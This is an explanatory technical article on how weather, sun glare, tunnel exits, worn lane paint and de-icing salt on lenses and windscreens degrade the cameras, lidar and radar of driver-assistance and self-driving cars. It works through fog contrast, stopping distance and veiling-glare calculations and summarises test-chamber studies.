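# How Weather, Road Salt, Glare and Worn Markings Defeat Self-Driving Perception, and How These Hazards Differ from Deliberate Attacks

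## How a car perceives the road and what can degrade it

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into lanes, objects, signs and distances. Cars that steer themselves depend on it for every decision, and a camera usually supplies most of the detail. Fog, low sun, road salt on the glass and worn lane paint are mundane hazards, meaning conditions that degrade perception without anyone intending it. In a deliberate attack, a person changes the scene or the sensor to make perception fail, for instance by sticking patches on a stop sign. Both can lead to the same wrong output, but the car industry handles them under separate standards. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) known as ISO 21448, covers systems that misjudge their surroundings although nothing in them is broken.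 It excludes cybersecurity threats.

A commuter might be driving east at sunrise in January with the car's steering assistance on. Road crews sprayed salt solution the evening before, and it has dried into brine lines, pale stripes that run along the lane like painted markings. The paint has worn thin. Mist in a hollow ahead blurs the outline of the next car. A lorry throws up salty spray, which dries to a film on the windscreen in front of the camera. As the road climbs out of the hollow, the sun comes level with the bonnet and the film scatters its light across the whole image. The image sensor saturates around the sun, while the shaded verge goes black. Few images in the perception software's training data look like this, and the software may mark a brine line as the edge of the lane. The tracking software carries that edge forward from frame to frame, and the planner steers by it. The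 driver gets no warning if the car's systems don't detect that the image is degraded.

### From the scene to the steering wheel

Perception begins with light from the sun, street lamps or headlamps reflecting off the road. A lane line is visible only because it reflects this light differently from the surrounding asphalt, so wear, salt and standing water can weaken the signal before it reaches any sensor. As the reflected light travels to the car, droplets and snowflakes scatter some of it out of its path and scatter other light in, so contrast drops with distance.

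ISO notes that a windscreen's optical properties can affect the safety of a camera behind it. Material stuck to the windscreen can also affect it. Soiling means salt, mud, water, ice or dust on a lens, sensor cover or windscreen. It is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it usually blurs or dims a patch of the image rather than appearing as a sharp speck. When bright light hits a dirty or scratched surface, it causes veiling glare, which is stray light that spreads over the image and lowers contrast everywhere.

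A camera turns light into numbers. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of a car's outward-facing sensors, divides the camera into the lens, the body, a colour filter, the image sensor and an image signal processor. The filter lets each pixel record only one colour. The processor then reconstructs full colour from neighbouring pixels and, in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas, extends the range of brightness that the picture can hold. Every sensor can record only a limited range of brightness. Too much light turns highlights plain white, too little turns shadows black, and no later step can recover detail that the sensor never recorded. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a collection of driving videos with artificial damage, sorts camera degradations into weather, optical and sensor families. It places video compression,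 which can remove detail after the sensor has recorded it, in the sensor family.

A trained network then interprets the numbers. Engineers train it on a large set of labelled images, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. In use, it returns lane positions and objects, each object with a confidence score, and the software discards any object that scores below a threshold. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, uses a threshold of 0.20 for the stop signs in its tests. A sign that scored 0.9 on a clear day might score 0.15 through mist, and the car would then drive as if the sign were not there.

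Scores tend to fall when the images a network receives in use no longer resemble its training data, a difference called distribution shift. It occurs when a network trained mostly on dry Californian roads is first used in a Michigan winter, even though the roads look normal to people who live there. Human drivers often cope with unfamiliar conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues judge computer vision models far less able to do so. According to them, the only known mitigation is to train on data that represent every possible road condition, which are costly to collect and label and never quite complete.

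Networks usually process single frames or short sequences, so tracking software links the detections over time. It matches a car in one frame to the same car in the next and estimates its speed and direction. Tracking can bridge a short gap when a wiper blade or a burst of spray blocks the view. It can also prolong a mistake, because a lane edge detected in the same place for twenty frames looks well established even if it isn't real.

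The planner uses the tracked lanes and objects to choose a path and a speed. In the traditional design, it has no access to the image, so it can't check the perception output against it. Some newer "end-to-end" systems train a single network to go from images to a path. This merges the software steps, but light must still pass through the air and the glass to reach the image sensor.

The last step is the warning or the fallback, which is what the system does when it cannot continue. ISO gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example of a situation that calls for a fallback. Either the driver or the system takes over the driving, or the car moves to a minimal risk condition, such as standing still on the shoulder. The system cannot start either the warning or the fallback without degradation detection, which is software that checks whether the sensors still work well enough.

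Many cars carry more than cameras, and the other sensors fail differently.

A camera captures colour and fine detail at low cost, so it suits signs, traffic lights and lane paint. It has to estimate distance from geometry, and darkness, glare and bad weather directly degrade its images.

Lidar sends out laser light and measures its return to build a three-dimensional map of points. It works in the dark, but fog, rain and snow scatter the beam, and mud or ice on the sensor's window blocks it.

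Radar uses radio waves to measure the distance and speed of objects, at a coarser resolution than the other two sensors. Possenti and colleagues point out that dirt on a radar's cover weakens its signal and that reflective surroundings produce "ghost" targets. *AD²* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, therefore overstates radar's reliability when it describes it as independent of light and weather.

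### Who is watching the road

The consequences of a blinded camera depend on whether a person is also watching the road. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE, provides the standard vocabulary for this and defines six levels of automation. ISO uses the same levels and divides the work as follows.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Provides the fallback | Operating domain |
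|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The operating domain in the last column, which standards call the "operational design domain", is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds for which a system is designed. It can be very narrow. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the Level 3 systems on German motorways worked only in good weather and, until recently, only up to 60 km/h.

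At Level 2, a driver-assistance system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise and remains responsible. A driverless system, such as a Level 4 robotaxi, drives without human supervision within set conditions. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over on request. Carmakers are losing interest in Level 3. BMW is dropping its version from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, tells buyers that every vehicle now for sale in the country needs the driver's full attention at all times.

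SAE's levels describe the feature in use at a given moment, not the car. They exclude automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance because these features intervene only momentarily. Both still rely on perception, so salt on the glass can disable them even in cars that aren't self-driving.

If the car on the sunrise road is running at Level 2, the driver can see the road independently of the camera and keep the car straight when the camera loses the lane. But the same sun is in the driver's eyes, and the driver may have stopped paying attention several miles back. Under SAE's definitions, an inattentive driver still has the role of driver and remains responsible, though a crash becomes more likely. ISO therefore treats falling asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 system as foreseeable misuse that designers have to take into account.

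At Level 4, no driver is there to correct the system, so it must detect that its view has degraded and bring the car to a safe stop, possibly using the cameras that have just failed. A driverless car therefore has a greater need for spare sensors and a cautious operating domain. S&P Global places liability on the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards. Level 2 systems must also detect degradation, because a late warning leaves the driver little time to react. This is the central issue in the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility.

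### Four kinds of error

Degraded images cause four kinds of error in the list of lanes and objects that the planner receives.

A self-driving car can miss an object altogether. Mist is a common cause, because a grey car in grey air has so little contrast that the network's score for it stays below the detection threshold. The planner then treats the lane as empty.

The perception system can report an object that does not exist or mistake a harmless one for a danger. ISO's example is an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. Drivers call this phantom braking, and the danger is being hit from behind. Lowering the confidence threshold would help the system detect more objects in mist, but it would also produce more of these false detections.

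The perception system can put a real lane or object in the wrong place. Brine lines and half-erased paint cause it to misplace lanes. With objects, the error is often in distance, which a single camera has to infer from cues such as apparent size and where a vehicle meets the road. Spray around the tyres hides that contact point. A misplaced lane is harder to catch than a missing one because the planner receives a complete, plausible lane.

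Finally, the output can be correct and come too late. A film of salt may not hide a stop sign but only delay its recognition until the car is close. Vassilev and colleagues make the cost explicit with a simple formula for stopping distance:

stopping distance = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds, f is the friction between tyre and road, and the result is in metres. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking begins, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and about 51 on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). If dirt on the lens delays recognition of the sign until it is 40 metres away, the car stops in time on the dry road but runs past the sign on the wet one. Each further half second of delay adds almost 7 metres.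 Weather that delays recognition often lengthens braking too, so a perception test that records only whether the network eventually found the sign will make a wet road look safer than it is.

Real failures mix these kinds. If the network labels a pedestrian as a stationary object, the car has in effect missed a person and detected an object that isn't there, and it will predict that the object won't move.

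### What "adversarial" means in this literature

In machine learning, "adversarial" normally means that somebody chose a sticker, projected image or pattern of light to make the network fail. Difficult conditions such as rain are called "adverse", but some researchers use "adversarial" for both. Vassilev and colleagues first distinguish "natural and adversarial driving factors", but later include weather and time of day in their "adversarial driving scenarios", along with vandalised signs and hidden objects. A lorry that happens to hide a stop sign is an ordinary hazard, whereas covering the sign so that cars will miss it is an attack, even though the camera may record much the same picture in both cases.

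"Fault" is nearly as ambiguous. Safety engineers use it to mean a defect in the system, such as a dead pixel or a software bug, and ISO 26262 covers the resulting hazards. A camera obscured by a film of salt has no defect in this sense. Possenti and colleagues follow common practice in perception research and call glare and fog faults, but they assign them to ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but still interpret the road incorrectly. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's security weaknesses. A claim that a system is "fault-tolerant" or "adversarially robust" may therefore concern a broken sensor, fog or an attack, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

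## Fog, rain, falling snow and sun glare

Fog is the easiest bad weather to put into numbers, because a single equation describes most of what it does to an image. Its droplets weaken the light from an object and scatter daylight and headlamp light towards the camera from all along the line of sight. This added light is the airlight, and it makes distant things look pale. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenes, use the standard form of the equation, Koschmieder's law:

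I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness the surface at that pixel would have in clear air. A is the brightness of the fog itself, which the camera records where the fog is too deep to see through. The distance to the surface is d, in metres. The extinction coefficient β is the rate per metre at which the fog removes light from a beam. The transmission t is the share of the surface's light that gets through the fog, from 1 in perfectly clear air down to 0.

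Meteorological optical range, V, is the distance at which the atmosphere reduces a light beam to 5% of its strength. Setting t to 0.05 in the equation gives β = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. At an optical range of 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre. For a car 50 m ahead, t is then exp(−0.03 × 50), or about 0.22, so it keeps about 22% of its contrast.

The contrast between two surfaces at the same distance shrinks by exactly the factor t, because the airlight is the same for both and cancels when one brightness is subtracted from the other. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 60 in clear air, a white van beside it 180, and the fog 200. At 50 m the camera records about 169 for the car and 196 for the van, so the difference between them falls from 120 to 27.

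| Distance to the object | Contrast left, optical range 50 m | Contrast left, optical range 100 m | Contrast left, optical range 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| 25 m | 22% | 47% | 69% |
| 50 m | 5% | 22% | 47% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 5% | 22% |

A car travelling at 48 km/h needs roughly 50 m to stop on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the low value that Vassilev and colleagues assume. Its perception software must therefore recognise a stationary vehicle from at least that far away. In fog with an optical range of 100 m, a vehicle 50 m away has little more than a fifth of its normal contrast.

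### Fog in a test chamber

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect in real droplets. The three Daimler researchers parked a car in a 30-metre fog chamber at Clermont-Ferrand in France and moved boards that reflect 5%, 50% and 90% of the light away from the car's camera. As the fog thickened, the 90% board looked darker, the 5% board looked brighter and the 50% board hardly changed. The equation predicts this, since every surface's apparent brightness approaches that of the fog. At an optical range of 30 to 40 m, the ordinary camera showed little except retroreflective objects such as a construction sign, which send headlamp light straight back. The pedestrian mannequins at the far end of the chamber were no longer visible. Contrast fell about equally in fogs with average droplet diameters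 of 2 and 6 micrometres.

Koschmieder's law fits best in daylight and uniform fog. At night, the airlight comes mostly from headlamps and depends on where their beams point, so the equation matched Bijelic and colleagues' measurements only after they gave the airlight its own extinction coefficient. They then switched on the high beams of a second car facing the camera, in thinner fog with an optical range of 50 to 60 m. By the equation, a board 15 m away should have kept about 44% of its contrast, but the boards became almost indistinguishable from about that distance onwards. The fog had spread the light from the oncoming headlamps into large bright blobs that would have hidden people standing in front of or near that car.

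A whole image can have high contrast even when an object in it has little contrast with its surroundings. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, drove a white Audi towards a camera, a lidar and a radar in a test hall in Ingolstadt, starting 20 m away. In fog with a visibility of about 8 m, the detection network's confidence score for the car came close to its dry-weather level only at short range. The daytime fog images still had the highest overall contrast of any test condition, because the fog spread the pixel values over a wider range, so overall contrast would have been a misleading measure of image quality.

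Dehazing software tries to work backwards through the equation from I to J. It can stretch the 27 steps of difference between the car and the van back to 120, but it stretches the image noise too. Only 6 steps are left at 100 m, and at 200 m only 0.3 of a step, which an ordinary 8-bit image cannot store because its 256 levels are whole numbers. Panwar and colleagues also conclude from their simulations that a dehazer can restore the appearance only of what survived the fog.

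### Rain, snow, spray and wet roads

Raindrops are a millimetre or more across, hundreds of times wider than the droplets in the chamber, and there are far fewer of them in each cubic metre of air. An ordinary shower therefore dims a distant car much less than fog does. The difficulty comes from individual drops, which the camera records as streaks. A drop falling at 6 metres per second moves 6 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. The car's own motion stretches the streak further, because at 100 km/h the camera travels 28 cm in the same time. Each drop covers a given pixel for only a small part of the exposure, so the streaks are faint and partly transparent, but they still add thin edges that aren't on the road and that change position in every frame.

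Darkness makes the streaks longer because the camera needs more time to collect enough light. Sezgin and colleagues recorded their blurriest images at night, and suggest this was partly because the camera automatically lengthened its exposure.

Snowflakes fall more slowly than raindrops, at around a metre per second, and are wide and white enough to hide objects behind them. A flake 1 cm across and 1 m from the lens looks as wide as a person half a metre wide standing 50 m away. The flake is usually gone within a frame or two, and tracking software can bridge a gap that short. In heavy snowfall another flake soon takes its place, and the many flakes further away merge into a white veil that acts much like fog. At night the headlamps light the nearest flakes most strongly, making them brighter in the image than the objects the car needs to detect.

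No single value of β describes such a scene, or one with spray. A lorry on a wet motorway throws up a cloud of fine droplets much denser than the rain around it. The cloud behaves like a patch of fog that travels with the lorry, hiding whatever is behind or beside the wheels. It thickens with speed and standing water, shifts with every gust and persists after the rain has stopped. Some of the spray also lands on the camera of the car behind.

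Water on the road surface causes a separate problem, which is worst at night. Dry asphalt is rough and scatters headlamp light in all directions, including back to the car. A film of water smooths the surface, so most of the light reflects forwards, away from the camera, and the road and its markings look darker. The wet surface also reflects other vehicles' lights into the lens. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) calls such effects "environmental illusions" and simulates reflections of the sun, street lamps and vehicles. According to the paper, a low sun on a road after rain can hide the lane markings completely. A driver can often see past a reflection by moving their head a little, but a camera fixed behind the windscreen can't change its viewing angle until the car moves.

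### Glare

Glare includes several effects that often occur together, and the simplest is saturation. A pixel collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it, up to a fixed limit, and every brightness above that limit produces the same number. The sun, the sky around it and a white van in front of it may all become one white patch. The image then doesn't show the van's outline, and it doesn't record how bright the sun was, which matters when software tries to remove the glare.

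A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. If this range is too small for a scene, the sensor loses detail in the bright parts, the dark parts or both. At night, lamps can be five orders of magnitude brighter than dark areas close to them, according to *ISETHDR* (2024), which simulates driving scenes from the physics of light. A plain 12-bit image has only 4,096 levels. If the exposure is short enough to keep the lamp just under the top level, an area 100,000 times darker is about 24 times too dim to reach the lowest step and comes out black. A longer exposure brings out the dark area but saturates the region around the lamp. Even a perfect sensor would struggle in the dark parts, because so few photons arrive there that random variation in their number hides small differences in brightness.

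Veiling glare damages parts of the image that are neither too bright nor too dark. Even a clean lens produces some, because light bounces between its surfaces. The loss is easy to calculate. Engineers often express the contrast between two surfaces as

contrast = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the luminances of the surfaces, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). For surfaces of 100 and 50 cd/m², the contrast is 50/150, or 0.33. If stray light adds 500 cd/m² to both, they become 600 and 550, and the contrast falls to 50/1,150, or about 0.04. The surfaces still differ by 50, just as before, but that difference now sits on top of a bright veil.

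Fog and veiling glare look alike because both add light to the image, but fog also weakens the light from the object, increasingly so with distance. Glare inside the lens affects a pedestrian at 5 m as much as one at 50 m if they appear in the same part of the image. Subtracting the added light afterwards helps only partly because random variation remains. This variation grows with the square root of the amount of light, so in this example the noise in the comparison between the two surfaces rises about 2.8 times while the difference between them stays the same.

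Glare depends heavily on the quality of the lens, and cameras on self-driving cars often have simple lenses without anti-glare coatings, to limit cost and size. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024) describes the stray light with a glare spread function, which gives the amount of light from a single bright point that lands at each distance from it. An ideal camera would focus all of that light onto one pixel, but in a real camera a lamp in one corner of the image can brighten the opposite corner, so the function has to cover an area twice as wide and twice as high as the image.

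Light from just outside a camera's field of view, or near its edge, is often the most likely to cause glare, according to *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025), a paper on testing a lorry that reverses by itself. A camera on a car heading slightly away from the sunrise can therefore lose contrast across the whole image without any saturated pixels. Glare depends so much on the lens, its coatings and the strength of the source that the paper describes simulation as unreliable for it and calls for tests with real hardware.

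### Tunnel exits and oncoming lights

A tunnel exit combines all of these effects. Inside the tunnel, the camera uses a long exposure to suit the dim walls. The exit is a small patch of daylight that saturates first, and any vehicle in front of it loses its outline. As the patch grows, the camera shortens the exposure, and the rest of the tunnel turns black in the image. If this adjustment takes half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 m before the image is usable again.

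*Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (Mehra, Riffard and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary colour camera with a short-wave infrared camera, which records reflected light at wavelengths somewhat longer than the eye can see. The test followed two vehicles through a tunnel over about 200 frames. At the entrance, the colour camera did better because one vehicle was in a dark area where colour and texture still set it apart. Near the exit, glare hit the windscreen, and detections from the colour camera dropped sharply while those from the infrared camera held fairly steady. The two cameras performed about equally once both vehicles were back in normal daylight.

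The same researchers also collected other frames with windscreen glare. The network found 33% of the labelled objects in the colour images and 72% in the infrared images. This gap shows how bad glare can get but very little about how often it matters, because the researchers selected the frames to show an infrared advantage. In the full set of roughly 100,000 image pairs, the strictest of their automatic comparisons found the colour camera better in 3.7% of pairs and the infrared camera better in 1.7%, and was inconclusive for 61.5%. Some of the difference under glare may also come from the two cameras' lenses and exposure settings rather than from the wavelength.

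Oncoming headlamps cause a similar failure at night on a smaller scale. *ISETHDR* gives the example of a pedestrian in front of a bright light. Lens flare can hide the pedestrian because it adds light around the lamp in the image that isn't there in the scene, and this light can be brighter than the pedestrian's clothes.

*PaniCar* (2025) finds that an emergency vehicle's flashing lights lower a detection network's confidence in some frames, so a driver-assistance camera can lose track of a vehicle parked in plain view. The effect occurred in several detection networks and in commercial driver-assistance systems, mostly in the dark, and its pattern changed with the pattern of the lights. A test on single photographs taken between flashes would miss it.

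### What better cameras can recover

Exposure control sets the shutter time and electronic amplification for the whole image, usually from the brightness of earlier frames. It works well for dusk or a passing cloud, but it cannot brighten a shaded verge while darkening the sun next to it. It also cannot restore contrast lost to fog or stray light. For example, halving the exposure turns brightness values of 600 and 550 into 300 and 275, leaving their contrast at 0.04.

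A high-dynamic-range (HDR) camera can record a wider range of brightness in one image. One common method combines a short exposure, which keeps bright areas from saturating, with a long exposure that brings out dark ones. If the two are a hundredth of a second apart, a car approaching at 100 km/h moves 28 cm between them, and its edges may appear twice. *A DMD-Based Adaptive Modulation Method for High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026), a paper about measuring how materials stretch under bright light, lists such motion artefacts as the main weakness of this approach. Sensors that give neighbouring pixels different sensitivities avoid the delay but lose resolution. Logarithmic sensors compress bright light more than dim light, but their images have low contrast. The paper's table lists no core weakness for its own design, so it is not a neutral ranking, but the drawbacks it lists for the other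 methods follow from how they work.

HDR helps most when the scene has plenty of contrast but the sensor can't capture it all. At a tunnel exit, it may show the road inside and the cars outside in the same image. It helps much less with veiling glare, because the stray light mixes with the image before it reaches the pixels. A perfect HDR sensor would record the 600 and 550 in the earlier example accurately, but it would not restore contrast lost to glare or fog.

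Alam and colleagues note that very bright sources, such as headlamps at night or the sun at the end of a tunnel, can exceed the range of even an HDR camera. Glare-removal software usually calculates how much stray light each bright point has added and subtracts it, a process called deconvolution. This requires the true brightness of the source, but a saturated pixel gives only a lower limit. Alam and colleagues therefore estimate the missing brightness from the darkest parts of the image. If something that should be almost black looks grey, stray light must be reaching that part of the image, and the amount of grey indicates how bright the source is.

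The estimate needs enough dark areas in the picture and not too much noise in them. A snowy road in low sun may meet neither condition. Alam and colleagues report that their method improves detection, tracking and lane finding in glare, though for several of these tasks they scored it against the same network's output on an evenly lit version of the scene. This measures how well the method restores the network's usual output, including its usual mistakes. They also assume that a simple hood can deal with light from outside the frame, but *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) notes that hoods and anti-reflective coatings don't always eliminate flare, and that protective filters in front of a lens make it more likely. A camera mounted behind a windscreen also has glass in front of its lens, and that glass is usually dirtier than a photographer's filter.

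### Lidar and radar in the same weather

Fog weakens a lidar's laser light on the way to an object and again on the way back. This reduces the returning signal by the factor exp(−2βd), on top of its normal decline with distance. At an optical range of 100 m, fog leaves 5% of the signal from an object 50 m away, while a camera retains 22% of the object's contrast. Droplets close to the sensor also scatter light back. When this backscatter is stronger than the weakened echo from a real object, the lidar reports a point in mid-air and may miss the object behind it.

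*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) tested four lidars from Velodyne and Ibeo in the same French chamber. The Velodyne models' specified range in clear air was 120 m for a highly reflective target. In fog with an optical range below 40 m, none of the four lidars detected a board more than 25 m away, even one that reflected 90% of the light. By the formula above, fog with an optical range of 40 m leaves only about 2.4% of the signal from a target 25 m away. A car at 48 km/h needs 26 m to stop even on dry asphalt. The test probably overstates the sensors' range in fog, because the boards faced them directly and had become wet and shiny.

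A cloud of false points also surrounded the Velodyne sensors. Recording the last echo of each pulse as well as the strongest one, and adjusting the sensitivity, added only a few metres of range. More laser power helped in dense fog, but eye-safety rules limit it, and too much power can overload the detector in clear air. Bijelic and colleagues suspected that the automatic power control made matters worse. It may have registered strong echoes from nearby droplets as an adequate signal, and on average it ran at level 5 of 7. The sensors date from 2018 or earlier, so the exact distances are a poor guide to current products, but light from any lidar at a similar wavelength still has to travel through the fog and back.

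Rain reduces the number of points a lidar records less than dense fog does, but the loss is still large. In the Ingolstadt hall, the lidar recorded about 14,000 points on the ground in dry conditions, about 8,000 in rain and about 2,000 in fog. Sezgin and colleagues attribute part of the loss in rain to puddles, which deflect the laser beam away from the sensor as a wet road deflects headlamp light. Spray in the air in front of the car has a similar effect. Gordon (2026), in *Are self-driving cars safe to manoeuvre coastal B.C.'s rainy roads?*, lists distorted laser pulses among the difficulties robotaxis will face in Vancouver.

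Radar passes through fog almost unhindered because fog droplets are too small relative to its wavelength to scatter much of it. A 77 GHz car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, while the droplets measure between about 1 and 40 micrometres, at least a hundred times less. Lidar's wavelength is close to the size of the droplets, so fog scatters it strongly. Panwar and colleagues therefore leave the radar data unchanged in their simulated fog. Physics and earlier measurements make this a reasonable assumption, but it means that their dataset cannot be used as evidence that radar works in fog.

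In the hall tests, which covered only 20 m, the radar detected the approaching Audi with many points in every condition, including fog. Raindrops, which are much closer in size to the radar's wavelength than fog droplets are, showed up as false objects out to about 5 m in light rain (16 mm per hour) and about 11 m in very heavy rain (98 mm per hour). Heavy rain also produced the fewest points on the car, and a film of water on the radar's cover may have contributed. Neither the chamber nor the hall tests included snow. Dry flakes reflect radio waves more weakly than raindrops of the same mass, whereas wet snow behaves more like rain.

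Radar can measure the distance and speed of a large object, such as one 60 m ahead and closing at 10 metres per second, but it cannot detect the number on a speed limit sign or distinguish a painted line from asphalt. The robotaxi company Waymo uses imaging radar, which produces a more detailed picture than ordinary car radar but still cannot detect lane markings hidden by fog.

### Thermal and gated cameras

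A thermal camera records heat that objects emit, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres. Short-wave infrared cameras like the one in the tunnel depend on reflected light, so their results don't apply to thermal cameras. A person at night stands out in a thermal image without any lighting, and oncoming headlamps barely affect the image. In fog, the benefit depends on droplet size. The longest of these wavelengths is seven times the diameter of the 2-micrometre droplets in the chamber, so the radiation can pass many of them. It is only about twice the diameter of the 6-micrometre droplets, which scatter the radiation much more strongly. Dense fog with large droplets can therefore remove most of the advantage.

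Thermal cameras also have to sit outside the windscreen, where no wiper protects them, because ordinary glass blocks thermal infrared. Lane paint is usually at almost the same temperature as the road, and rain brings different surfaces closer to the same temperature, which reduces contrast in the image. A thermal camera can help detect pedestrians, but it can't replace an ordinary camera for signs and lanes.

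A gated camera avoids backscatter by firing a short laser pulse and opening its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back. In the Clermont-Ferrand chamber, a delay of 90 billionths of a second excluded everything nearer than 13.5 m, including the brightest part of the fog. With an optical range of 30 to 40 m, the gated camera still showed the mannequins that the ordinary camera had lost. The oncoming high beams hardly affected it, because a filter blocked nearly all light except the laser's colour. The laser is subject to the same eye-safety limits as lidar, and objects closer than the chosen distance require a separate exposure.

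These differences between sensors are the physical basis of the dispute over camera-only cars, but adding sensors creates another problem, because their readings can conflict. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions based on real drives in fog, rain, sleet and snow, labels each object by whether the camera, the lidar and the radar show it fully, partly or not at all. The same object often needs different labels for different sensors. When the optical range is 40 m, a lorry 60 m ahead keeps about 1% of its contrast in the camera image and is probably beyond the reach of the lidar, but the radar may detect it clearly. The car's software then has to decide whether to brake for an object that only the radar shows, when radar also produces ghosts.

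## De-icing salt, dirt, ice and water on the camera

Dirt on the camera stays with the car, unlike fog, which the car can drive out of. De-icing salt is one of the most persistent kinds of dirt. Road crews scatter it as grains or spray it as brine, which dries into lines of salt on the road. Melting snow then dissolves the salt. Salt water freezes at a lower temperature than fresh water, so a salted road can stay wet at −5 °C, when an untreated one would be frozen. Tyres throw the salty water into the air, and some lands on the cars behind.

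The water then evaporates and leaves the salt on the glass. A drop 1 mm across that is 10% salt by weight contains about 0.06 mg of salt. If the drop dries over a spot 2 mm wide, the deposit averages 8 micrometres thick, more than ten times the wavelength of visible light. Thousands of these spots overlap into a film, and repeated wetting and drying builds the film into a crust, usually mixed with grit and soot.

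A film of salt water on the camera is fairly transparent while wet, but it turns white as it dries because the surfaces of the salt crystals scatter light. A camera may therefore work tolerably in spray and do worse half an hour later on a dry, sunny road. Ordinary road salt also absorbs water from the air when the relative humidity is above about 75%, so a dried crust can turn liquid and dry out again without any new spray.

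### Blocked, scattered and bent light

A grain of salt on the glass is far too close to be in focus. Light from a distant pedestrian reaches the camera as a bundle of almost parallel rays, as wide as the lens's aperture, the opening that admits light. Suppose the aperture is 3 mm wide and an opaque, round grain 1 mm wide sits in front of it. The share of the light that the grain blocks is the ratio of the two areas:

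blocked share = (1 mm / 3 mm)² = 1/9, or about 11%

The other 89% passes around the grain and still forms a sharp image of the pedestrian, who looks slightly darker. The grain also blocks part of the light from neighbouring directions, so the dimming covers a broad patch with soft edges. If the grain is 10 mm in front of the aperture, the dimmed patch is about 23° wide in total, with the full 11% loss across the central 11° or so. On a windscreen 50 mm in front of the aperture, the same grain dims a patch about 5° wide, with the full loss across the central 2° or so. A lump of mud at least as wide as the aperture would block all the light at the centre of the patch.

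Dimming alone does little harm. It darkens a pedestrian and the road behind by the same proportion, so the contrast between them stays the same, and a slightly longer exposure makes up for the lost light. A network can tolerate a good deal of dimming as long as the deposits are small and opaque.

Scattered light is a bigger problem because it causes veiling glare. Suppose a low sun delivers 30,000 lux to a salt film, and the film scatters 5% of that light evenly in all forward directions. This adds a veil of 0.05 × 30,000 / π, or about 480 candelas per square metre, to the whole image. The contrast between surfaces of 100 and 50 candelas per square metre then falls from 0.33 to less than 0.05. If the car enters the shade of a building and only 1,000 lux reaches the glass, the same film leaves a contrast of about 0.27. Real films scatter more light close to the sun's direction than far from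 it, so the haze is uneven, but the sun still turns a barely noticeable film into a serious hazard. Oncoming headlamps have a similar effect at night.

Water droplets mainly bend light. Each one acts as a small, strong lens that gathers light from a wide angle, so the camera records a blurred mixture of road, sky and headlamps where the drop sits. A lane line that passes behind the drop can break, bend or vanish. The thesis *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) contrasts droplets, which move, with thick mud, which dries quickly and then stays in the same place in the image. A salty droplet distorts the view while it is wet and leaves a spot that scatters light when it dries.

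Salt can also cause lasting damage. Possenti and colleagues list as a possible fault the corrosion of a camera's seals by salt and humidity, which can let moisture inside. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) adds that salt water may damage the lens and camera body enough for outside substances to reach the circuits. Cleaning the front of the lens can remove a salt film but not moisture that has condensed behind the lens.

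### Where the camera sits

The camera that follows lanes and vehicles ahead usually sits behind the windscreen, near the rear-view mirror. The glass keeps salt and grit a few centimetres from the lens, so the dirt dims smaller patches of the image. Wipers and washers clean that part of the windscreen, and the car's heating can clear ice from it. But a film on such a large sheet of glass can catch sunlight from many directions.

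Parking and surround-view cameras have less protection. *Woodscape Fisheye Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes the usual arrangement of four wide-angle "fisheye" cameras, one at the front, one at the rear and one on each wing mirror. Their lenses are exposed, so dirt settles directly on them and each speck affects a wide patch of the image. The rear camera is especially likely to get dirty because air swirling behind a moving car carries spray from the tyres back onto the bodywork.

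The insurer AXA warns drivers that rain and snow can leave salt or dirt on the reversing camera and blur its picture. Automotive World, a trade publication, quotes advice to clean the camera on arrival at work, because dirt from the morning commute otherwise dries onto the lens by the end of the day and the driver notices it only when backing out. A driver can still look over their shoulder, but a driverless car that relies on the same camera needs another sensor or has to stay where it is.

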